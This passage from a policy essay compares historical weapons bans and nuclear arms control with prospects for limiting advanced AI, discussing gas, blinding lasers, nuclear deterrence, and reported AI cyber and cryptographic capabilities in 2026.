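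Low military value explains the difference well. Mines would slow a Russian advance, whereas gas would do little to troops with good masks and might drift over the defenders' own towns. A strong taboo would also explain it. The stigma on mines did not restrain these governments once they thought they needed the weapon, but the stigma on gas is older and stronger. The episode therefore supports the view that military value matters, but does not show that it alone keeps states in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is also close to a single observation, because the five countries are neighbours that share an enemy and four of them coordinated their decisions.

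### Too few cases, judged too late

Crootof drew her eight factors from bans and attempted bans on nine kinds of weapon or warfare, and she does not say how much each factor matters. With so many factors and so few cases, an analyst can explain nearly any outcome afterwards, for example by crediting campaigners when states ban an effective weapon and citing effectiveness when they keep a notorious one. Her last factor, commitment by enough states, is hard to separate from the success of a ban. Disruptiveness, a factor on Watts's list, is similarly hard to separate from effectiveness, because the weapons that upset a military order are usually the effective ones.

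The cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent tests of whether military value predicts which weapons are banned. Lamberth and Scharre point out that ancient prohibitions on poison helped bring about the bans on both chemical and biological weapons, and that the campaign against mines probably made the one against cluster munitions possible.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because most ratings of a weapon's value come from authors who already know whether states banned it. The disagreement between Crootof and Watts over gas shows how much these ratings depend on judgement. A fairer test would use what military staffs wrote before the negotiations began and include weapons that nobody tried to ban. Armies drop many poor weapons without a treaty, and those cases don't show whether low value leads to prohibition.

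The frameworks also omit technologies that states considered and then abandoned. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collects such cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), which he describes as work in progress. His military examples include:

- radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up;
- the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, which he says treaties brought to an end;
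- nuclear-powered aircraft, which fell victim to cost and to worries about accidents;
- a bomb of 10 gigatons, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which the physicist Edward Teller proposed and nobody built;
- most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered.

Maas thinks people underestimate how often states hold back from building dangerous new weapons, because the weapons that were never built are less memorable than those that were. When people do hear of such a case, they tend to assume that the technology would never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. But in some of his cases, states seem to have held back because of concern about risk, a treaty commitment, international standing or public pressure.

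Maas's list corrects the sample, but it is weaker evidence against the low-value rule than its length suggests. Many of the projects on it were stopped because they were too expensive, too risky or redundant, which is close to saying that they had little value over replacement. An aircraft with a nuclear reactor on board had to compete with ordinary bombers and missiles. Teller's bomb would have destroyed far more than any war plan required. A case counts against the rule only if there is evidence that the officials who stopped the project expected it to work and to be worth its price. Maas accepts that motives are often difficult to establish, and for most of the list they have yet to be established.

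He is also cautious about applying these cases to AI. States have found it easier to hold back on their own when a technology needed many years of work before it produced results, offered no profit along the way, belonged to a single institution, or when the public was averse to it. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", but it moved the money to other computing projects and nobody committed to stop trying to build such machines.

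### Weapons that armies have not yet fielded

A weapon that no army has fielded ought to be easier to ban, because nobody depends on it for defence and no branch of the armed forces has careers and budgets tied up in it. Lamberth and Scharre list several such bans that succeeded, including bans on placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed, using the environment as a weapon, and building military bases in Antarctica or on the Moon. Most of these bans covered things that states had little immediate reason to want.

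Uncertainty about a weapon's value can also make a ban less likely, because a government may not want to give up a weapon before it knows what the weapon is worth. It may know equally little about the harm. CNAS notes that nobody fully understood the horror of gas or of nuclear weapons until armies had used them. Those who draft a ban early must also guess how the technology will develop. In 1899 states agreed to stop dropping explosives from balloons for five years, partly because they were giving up little. When they tried to renew the ban in 1907, aircraft had begun to look promising, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it.

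The history of blinding lasers shows both effects. For almost a decade, proposals for a ban failed because states regarded such weapons as "science fiction", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019). By 1995 the danger was easier to believe in. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development, though Watts says they seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical sensors. That year states agreed to a protocol prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in combat. By July 2024 the protocol had 110 parties, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

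Crootof thinks the ban on blinding lasers may be the most successful weapons ban ever. It was also among the bans that restricted armies least, since they could still use lasers for aiming, measuring distances and temporarily dazzling people. American troops used dazzlers in Iraq in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. The timing also seems to have helped. The ban came after the weapon had become credible enough to worry about but before any army relied on it, a period that may be short.

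States have leaned towards waiting before deciding whether to regulate weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his six traits to these weapons and found that only some favoured regulation. He concluded that a widely ratified ban was unlikely in the near future, mainly because states were unsure how effective the weapons would be.

Uncertainty made a ban harder in that case but easier in 1899, when the delegates at The Hague knew even less about gas shells. Expectations probably explain the difference. The delegates thought gas shells were unimportant, so they risked little by renouncing them. A government that suspects a technology may decide future wars has a reason to keep developing it, even if the suspicion later proves wrong. Lamberth and Scharre observed that many militaries see AI this way.

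## Nuclear weapons: a replacement for gas, and a weapon limited but not given up

The one use of gas that depended little on its performance in battle was to discourage an enemy from using it first. After 1945 the United States, and later the Soviet Union, could retaliate far more destructively with nuclear weapons. This made it easier for both to give up their chemical arsenals, although doing so took more than forty years and better conventional weapons also contributed. Neither the United States nor Russia has given up its nuclear weapons, which can kill far more people than gas and are at least as indiscriminate.

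### American policy, 1950–1997

For much of the Cold War, the United States was unsure what its gas was for. In 1950 it planned to use gas only in retaliation. From 1956, according to *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*, it was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make its forces more effective. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) acknowledged that the country still had no fully developed policy on either.

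President Richard Nixon had ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, the first in over 15 years according to his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). On 25 November 1969 he renounced biological weapons but kept gas. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), gave the chemical programme two purposes, to deter other countries from using gas and to retaliate if they did. Nixon reaffirmed an earlier promise not to use lethal gas first and extended it to incapacitating chemicals. He exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. He also promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, which did not approve it until December 1974.

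The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, a set of briefing notes for Nixon's national security adviser, shows that nuclear weapons already figured in this debate. No agency wanted the option of using lethal gas first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to be able to match a full-scale chemical attack, but that capability would have required tripling the stocks overseas and cost at least $2 to 3 billion. The defence secretary's office thought such a force "redundant at best", because nuclear weapons had to be taken into account. It thought a smaller stock would be enough to keep an enemy uncertain. But the notes also include the question of whether gas gave a president a real "middle option" short of nuclear war.

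An interagency group considered that question in the mid-1970s, in its *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group*. The group wrote that nuclear weapons "may or may not be as credible" a deterrent to gas as gas itself. It expected troops in protective suits to be at a serious disadvantage unless they could force the attacker to wear them too. Retaliating with gas might restore the balance without nuclear weapons, or at least delay the decision to use them.

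The arsenal they described was poorly prepared for this. The United States had about 22,400 tons of agent, nearly half of it in bulk containers rather than munitions. Only 2% was in West Germany, enough shells to support four to seven American divisions for about a week. Fewer than half of all US Army troops had protective clothing liners. The group warned that unless the allies corrected these weaknesses, tactical nuclear weapons might be their only effective answer to a large chemical attack. This neglect suggests that the US government probably did not think its security depended on gas.

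The Soviet Union had more gas than the United States, though nobody outside it knew how much. On 1 June 1990, when President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev were about to sign an accord on destroying most of their stocks, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviets put their stock at under 50,000 tons and the Pentagon estimated it at 75,000. The American stock was 25,000 to 30,000 tons. Both countries agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002. According to fact sheets from the White House (1990), they would cut them to 500 tons by the eighth year of a worldwide treaty. A conference would then decide whether enough other states had joined to justify destroying the rest.

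The accord never entered into force, and Bush soon gave up the condition on the last 500 tons. On 13 May 1991, about ten weeks after the end of the Gulf War, the White House (1991) announced that the United States would renounce gas for any purpose, including retaliation, once a global convention took effect. It would also destroy all its stocks within ten years of the convention taking effect, whatever other states did. American forces had just defeated Iraq's army, which had long experience of chemical warfare, and Bush had decided before the fighting began not to answer Iraqi gas with gas.

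The convention still needed the Senate's approval. By mid-1996, 160 states had signed it and 61 had ratified it, four short of the number needed to bring it into force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*. Opponents, led by Senator Jesse Helms, argued that inspectors could not catch cheats, that the most dangerous states would stay out, and that members might have to share chemical technology with hostile governments. Supporters replied that a 1985 law already obliged the United States to destroy most of its arsenal, so the treaty would mainly bind others. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition against Iraq, told senators that the country did not need gas for future wars. The Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

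### Threatening nuclear retaliation for gas

Before the Gulf War, Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or sponsored terrorism. In January 1991, Secretary of State James Baker took the letter to Geneva, where Tariq Aziz read it and refused to accept it. Baker told him that Americans would demand vengeance for a chemical attack and had the means to exact it. Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that Iraq might face nuclear retaliation, although Bush had already ruled it out.

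Iraq did not use gas against the coalition, and Iraqi officials said afterwards that they had feared nuclear retaliation. That may be true, but gas would also have been of little use against fast-moving troops with masks and suits. Bush's letter was also meant to deter Iraq from destroying Kuwaiti oil wells, but Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 of them.

Under President Bill Clinton, this kind of threat became a policy known as calculated ambiguity. The United States would not say whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, so an enemy had to allow for the possibility. In 1996 William Perry, the defence secretary, told senators considering the Chemical Weapons Convention that an attacker would have to fear any weapon in the American inventory. The policy made it easier to argue that the country could safely give up gas.

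The political scientist Scott Sagan objected in *The Commitment Trap* (2000) that threatening to answer a gas attack with nuclear weapons could lead to nuclear war. A threat deters because the government that makes it stakes its reputation on carrying it out. If the enemy uses gas anyway, the president may feel bound to use nuclear weapons to protect the credibility of future threats, even if doing that would otherwise be a bad choice.

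A nuclear threat can deter chemical attacks and still make nuclear use more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threat halves the chance of a chemical attack, from 10% to 5%, but raises the chance of a nuclear response to such an attack from 1% to 20%. The overall chance of nuclear use then rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Defenders of ambiguity can reply that a president may be able to bluff, as Bush did. But Baker revealed the bluff in his memoirs, so a later president might have to make a firmer commitment to be believed.

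Sagan preferred to threaten overwhelming conventional retaliation. The Obama administration moved in this direction in 2010, when it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their non-proliferation commitments. Any such state that used gas would instead face a "devastating conventional military response". Nuclear weapons had helped to make gas dispensable, but for the United States conventional weapons had become a better replacement for most of its possible uses.

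### Gas as a poor state's deterrent

States without nuclear weapons could draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. In 1988 Rafsanjani called chemical and biological weapons the poor man's atomic bomb. A country that could not build a nuclear weapon might still threaten a nuclear-armed neighbour's cities with nerve agent.

Egypt used lethal gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Syria built up its chemical arsenal after Israel repeatedly defeated it in conventional war. Both faced Israel, which was widely understood to have nuclear weapons but did not admit it. A Federation of American Scientists chronology records that participants at an international conference in Paris in January 1989 called for an early ban on chemical weapons. But Arab governments argued there that they should not have to give up gas while Israel kept nuclear weapons. Egypt, which denies having chemical weapons,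 still refuses to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In April 1990 Saddam Hussein openly threatened to burn half of Israel with chemical weapons if it attacked Iraq. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor nine years earlier, so he may have been trying to deter a second raid. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Iraq's Threat To Use Chemical Weapons* (1990) called his remarks "deplorable and irresponsible". In May 1991 Bush proposed curbs on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons throughout the Middle East, including Israel, Egypt and Syria, according to a White House fact sheet (1991). The regional talks that followed had broken down by 1995, largely because Egypt insisted on discussing Israel's nuclear weapons and Israel refused.

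Gas is a weak substitute for a nuclear deterrent. A missile loaded with sarin might kill many people in a crowded district but could not destroy a city, and Israel gave its citizens gas masks. Syria's chemical arsenal did not stop Israel from bombing a Syrian reactor in 2007. Still, these governments only had to think gas was a better threat than the others they could make, even if it was far worse than a nuclear weapon. In September 2013, Syria's ambassador to the United Nations described his country's chemical weapons as a deterrent to Israel's nuclear arsenal. Syria was then giving up its declared stock to avoid American air strikes, which its rulers evidently considered the more urgent danger.

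The eight states that declared chemical arsenals offer a rough test of whether nuclear weapons make gas easier to give up. The United States, Russia and India had nuclear weapons. South Korea, which is widely thought to be the one state that declared its stocks anonymously, had American nuclear protection. Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria had neither when they declared their stocks, so a nuclear deterrent was not necessary to give up gas, though Iraq and Syria acted under pressure from war or the threat of it. A deterrent was not sufficient either, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and, according to South Korean and American officials, thousands of tons of chemical agents.

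### Why nothing replaces a nuclear weapon

A government with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities if a few missiles survive. No other weapon gives it that assurance. Even with precise conventional weapons, it cannot credibly threaten to destroy a great power as a functioning society within an hour.

Defences have also reduced the value of nuclear weapons much less than masks reduced the value of gas. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control expert, makes this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026). In 1972 the United States agreed to limit missile defences partly because it judged that they could not give it an advantage. The Soviet Union could overwhelm any such system by building more missiles, which cost comparatively little. With gas, the defender's equipment was cheaper than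 the attacker's. It remains unclear whether advanced AI could weaken nuclear deterrence in some other way.

So nuclear weapons have a very high value over replacement for the states that have them. Those governments have limited the weapons because they are horrific, but have not given them up.

### What nuclear-armed states accepted instead

The first proposal was much more ambitious. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. It called for an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mines. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

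The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then work out the controls, and he insisted on keeping the veto. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb. Baruch's plan would have required it to stop that work and open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949.

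Later agreements left existing arsenals in place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, and the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has about 190 members, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Finke argues that states accepted unprecedented international inspections because they believed nuclear war threatened all of them.

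In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries had little reason to want a bomb, and others relied on an ally that had one.

American and Soviet negotiators also limited the size of their countries' arsenals. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, and later treaties set equal ceilings and then reduced them. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 by 2025, a cut of more than 80% that left both countries able to destroy each other. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the superpowers also held back on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

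Countries that wanted to go further adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. Its prohibitions resemble those of the ban on chemical weapons. Finke counts 95 states that have signed it, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not yet required any state to destroy them.

Even the limits on numbers have since weakened. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty capping their strategic forces, for five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021) recounts. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. That May, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

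Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend New START largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. It expresses doubt that a model built for two superpowers can work for three. France also plans to enlarge its arsenal, and the United States is investing in a large missile defence system. Before the treaty expired, the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* considered an informal promise by the United States and Russia to stay under the old limits, but warned that this would be an "unstable equilibrium" that either country could easily upset.

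### States that gave up the bomb

Some governments have nevertheless renounced nuclear weapons or the effort to build them.

| State | What it gave up | When | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A weapons programme | 1960s | Competing military needs; expected Western help in a war |
| South Korea | A weapons programme | 1970s | American pressure, backed by American protection |
| Argentina and Brazil | Programmes that could have led to weapons | By the early 1990s | Civilian rule, better relations and mutual inspections |
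| South Africa | Six finished bombs | 1989–1991 | Fewer outside threats; a wish to end its isolation |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet weapons on their territory | By 1996 | Russian control of the launch systems; security assurances and aid |
| Libya | A weapons programme | 2003 | Sanctions and American and British pressure |

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. Its government had feared Soviet and Cuban involvement in southern Africa, and it built the bombs more to alarm Western governments into helping it in a crisis than to use them in battle. By the time President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction, Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the arsenal's military value had fallen sharply. Some observers also suspect that the white government did not want a Black-led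 successor to inherit the bombs.

Most of the other cases are also compatible with the idea that states renounce weapons they can do without. Sweden and South Korea could hope to benefit from another country's nuclear weapons, which was cheaper than building their own. Ukraine had some 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil but could not readily launch them, although it might eventually have gained control of them.

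Later events have made these examples less attractive. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and in 2011 he was overthrown and killed in a revolt that NATO aircraft supported. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

### Does arms control work only between equals?

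McGuire, in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues from the nuclear treaties that two states have agreed to limit strategic weapons only when they were already at overall parity, or when one had concluded that it could not win the competition and preferred to accept a disadvantage. By his account, no leading state has ever signed away its overall advantage, and no state that still hoped to catch up has accepted limits that would prevent it from doing so. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, shortens this to the claim that past treaties succeeded because they regulated power between equals.

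The shorter claim is false. In 1963, when the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The 1990 chemical weapons agreement would have reduced two very unequal arsenals to the same limit.

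McGuire's full version can fit these cases, but only because it is flexible. He counts the test ban as a treaty of parity because its rules were identical for both sides and both had already tested a great deal. The missile treaty fits his other situation, since Gorbachev had decided that the Soviet Union could not afford the race. SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missiles, but McGuire counts it as parity because American missiles could carry more warheads. An analyst with this much freedom to choose what to measure could describe most agreements as either a deal between equals or a concession by the loser.

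Competition may also continue under parity. Cameron (2025) cites historical work on how American officials in the 1970s looked for a qualitative edge even while negotiating equal limits.

The timing of the nuclear agreements suggests that parity was not their only cause. McGuire notes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the test ban and a crisis hotline followed within nine months. The crisis gave both governments a much stronger sense of what they could lose, although it did not make their arsenals equal.

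The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to reconcile with McGuire's rule, though the rule covers only bilateral agreements. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. The United States gave up a building programme that might have made its navy the largest in the world. Japan accepted a lower limit partly because its navy minister doubted that it could win a building race against the Americans, which fits the second half of McGuire's rule. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 their government gave notice that it would leave the treaty. 19FortyFive points out that battleships are also easy to define and hard to hide, which helped the negotiators.

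The parity claim holds only in a weaker form, which is that a state will accept a limit if it expects to do at least as well under it as in continued competition. Parity makes this easier because neither side has to accept permanent inferiority. It can also make inspection safer. 19FortyFive suggests that China resisted transparency partly because its small arsenal was vulnerable to a first strike, and that its objections may fade as the arsenal grows. The Baruch Plan's failure fits this rule well, since the Soviet Union expected to end the American monopoly on its own. A leading state faces the same difficulty when it negotiates with a rival that expects to catch up, and McGuire thinks the United States and China are in that position over AI.

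### Limits short of renunciation

The nuclear record suggests that states are more likely to limit the spread, numbers or use of other highly valuable technologies than to give them up. Such limits let the holders keep most of what they value. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons even raised the value of existing arsenals, because fewer countries could match them. Caps on numbers saved money without removing the ability to retaliate, and governments lost little by not using the weapons when any use might bring retaliation. Giving them up would have removed the whole benefit, and each government would still have wondered whether its rivals had hidden a few bombs.

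But this is an inference from one technology, and much of it comes from one rivalry. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, and satellites could count missile silos without inspectors entering the country. A technology that spreads by copying, or that nobody can count from outside, might be equally valuable and much harder to limit. A government can also renounce nuclear weapons and keep its civilian reactors. If the same system provided both the military and the civilian benefits, states would have more to lose even from a partial limit.

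Caps also suited nuclear weapons because a government that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from doubling its arsenal. If each increase in a technology's power brought a further advantage, its holders would give up much more by accepting a cap. According to a War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on AI, some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, but a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

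Nuclear diplomacy also began after the United States had built and used the bomb, so it is weak evidence about whether states would renounce a technology of great expected value that none yet had. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when one country had the weapon and another was close behind. If no country had been ahead in 1946, neither side would have had to accept the other's monopoly, though each would still have had to trust that the other was not secretly building a bomb.

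## Whether advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage, and what could counter it

Little more than a year after the first large gas attack, British troops had masks that removed most of the danger. The strongest claims about AI rest on the assumption that rivals would not get an effective defense so quickly. On this view, one state could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. A government that believes this is possible has far more to fear from giving up advanced AI than any government had from giving up gas.

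### What a decisive advantage requires

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that advanced AI would give one state a decisive advantage only if it met two conditions. First, it would have to increase that state's military capability extremely quickly. If the increase were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep up, and they would have time to see where the leader was heading and stop it by threats or force. Second, the AI would have to defeat nuclear retaliation, since a few surviving missiles could be enough to deter the leader.

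Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet these conditions, as people who want the United States to race for it believe. They argue that racing would still be dangerous.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition, which also requires the leading state to be able to keep its position indefinitely. A lead that rivals would close in five years does not count. They think it is "not at all clear" that an advantage that meets this definition is possible, and they report that the forthcoming study they took the definition from finds it unlikely on technical grounds.

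A lesser advantage could still be very valuable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in other ways even though their nuclear deterrents still worked. Dan Hendrycks directs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplies training data for AI. The claim that states expect great value from AI requires only that they expect subnuclear dominance, or some smaller advantage. Naval powers refused to give up submarines even though no navy ever won a decisive advantage with them.

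### Cyber operations

One way a state could gain an advantage is by using AI for cyberattacks. A model searches an enemy's software for flaws, writes code to exploit them and moves from one machine to the next. Many copies can do this at once, so computing power limits the attack more than the supply of trained hackers does. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that hackers could switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that would burn out transformers that can take years to replace.

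Models improved quickly at the first part of this in 2026. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models then broke into a much better protected network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

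The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three separate domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. AISI had not planted a way in. The models began with a connection but no login, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research domain. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429.

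At those prices a government could afford to attack a great many networks. But this network had no security staff and no AI responding to alarms, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. A routing mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to shield those services. In a war between major powers, the attacker would face people who were expecting an attack, and would have to do lasting damage at a chosen moment, towards which recovering a password is an early step.

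Tests on real software and hardware also found limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

These limits may not last. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it takes human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have since exceeded the projection.

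### Broken cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the government and the companies were trying to calm markets after a week of conflicting warnings.

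This is stronger evidence for a military advantage than a break-in at a simulated company. A flaw in a widely used algorithm can expose many systems at once, and the victims may never notice. A government that alone knew how to exploit such a flaw might read its rivals' messages for years.

The state would have to keep the method secret, though, which could be hard. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third with comparable models might find them too. Replacement standards already exist, and a rival that adopts them ends the advantage. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any armed force relies on them for its most important communications. The secret could give one state a valuable head start in intelligence, perhaps until its rivals replaced their systems, but nothing in the companies' statement suggests that it would disable a nuclear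 arsenal.

### Weapons research

Hendrycks and his co-authors see superintelligence as important less as a weapon than as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies of it could, in theory, do the work of a million researchers. They assume that in practice the whole field would speed up only tenfold, which would still compress ten years of progress into one.

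The tenfold speedup could turn a small lead into a large one. If the leading state reached it three months before its rival, the leader would be two and a half years ahead, measured at the old pace, by the time the rival reached it too. Such a leap might satisfy the condition about speed.

However, AI might shorten the design of weapons far more than their construction. A ballistic missile interceptor needs flight tests and a production line, and a network of sensors to find submarines needs ships to lay it. The cryptographic findings come from a field with fewer physical delays, because finding a mathematical weakness doesn't require a factory. Research on materials, engines or sensors would run into such delays much sooner, unless AI also made the factories faster.

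### Command and intelligence

An army that finds targets sooner and decides faster can do more with the weapons it already has. Ukraine is the best-documented case. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that Ukrainian forces use AI to identify targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone footage, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. He attributes 70% to 80% of Russian casualties to drones and counts more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025.

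Many such figures come from Ukrainian officials, and they measure drones more than AI because they include human-piloted drones as well as self-guided ones. Still, Ukraine has held off a much larger army with a force built around drones and software, and Ferguson believes AI is becoming central to military power.

By contrast, in Ferguson's other case, the United States had the world's leading AI industry when it went to war with Iran in 2026, but he judges that it "lost a war it should have won". He blames expensive, outdated equipment and a shortage of drones. A Pentagon plan of December 2025 aimed to produce 300,000 drones by 2027. By his figures, Ukraine uses that many in 15 to 30 days.

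Ferguson is writing opinion, and nobody can check his belief that a modernised American force would have beaten Iran. His account of what went wrong is still useful because he expects so much from AI. Apart from nuclear weapons, he says military power depends on drone factories, AI, battlefield data for training, and an organisation able to use them all. The United States was well ahead in only some of these, and better models alone did not make up for the rest, even against a far weaker opponent.

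### Economic growth

AI systems that do the work of skilled employees would turn capital into labour. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that a country's power would then depend on how capable its AI is and how many AI chips it has. They give no growth figures.

Suppose two countries start with equal output, and AI raises growth in one of them to 10% a year while the other continues at 3%. After ten years, the first produces 2.59 times its original output and the second 1.34 times, so the first economy is about 1.9 times as large. If both spend the same share of output on defence, the first can pay for almost twice the forces.

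The result depends heavily on how long the second country keeps growing slowly. If it adopts the same technology after two years and then also grows at 10%, the leader's margin stops growing at 14%. But if the leader grew at 30% a year and the second country at 3%, the leader's economy would be ten times as large within a decade. Almost nothing in economic history resembles that, but people who expect AI to automate research as well as ordinary work do not think history is a good guide.

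Even a large economic lead would not overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, just as the American lead in warheads did not in 1963. The richer state could buy military dominance below the nuclear level, provided the rival did not catch up during the buildup.

### How slowly a general technology reaches an army

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make the best-known case against a sudden leap. In *Engines of power* (2023) they compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed warfare broadly but late, largely by improving factories, communications and the skills of the workforce. The country that invented the technology did not necessarily gain the most. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spreads through economies as gradually as earlier technologies did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader.

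Dumbacher (2025) reaches a similar view in *The Path of Most Resistance* by considering what kind of technology AI is. She classes artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work, with the internet and radio as information technology, which has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a water plant. Opponents also adapt. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so both armies now fly drones controlled through long optical fibres.

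AI may spread faster than electricity, which spread slowly because people had to wire buildings and redesign factories. A new model can run the same day in every data centre that has suitable chips, and AI might also help with its own adoption, for example by rewriting an army's old software. The disagreement is about which step is slowest. AI may remove the delay if that step is invention, but it removes less of it if the slowest step is production, training and the reform of military organisations, as Ferguson's account of the American failure suggests.

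AI can change cyber operations faster than other military activities, because the targets are already computers and the attacker needs no new factories. Cyber operations are therefore the most likely source of a sudden advantage. But a victim can often repair or disconnect its computers, and most of its missiles would still be in their silos and submarines. The uses of AI that might threaten those missiles depend on hardware, which gives rivals more warning.

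### What would play the part of the gas mask

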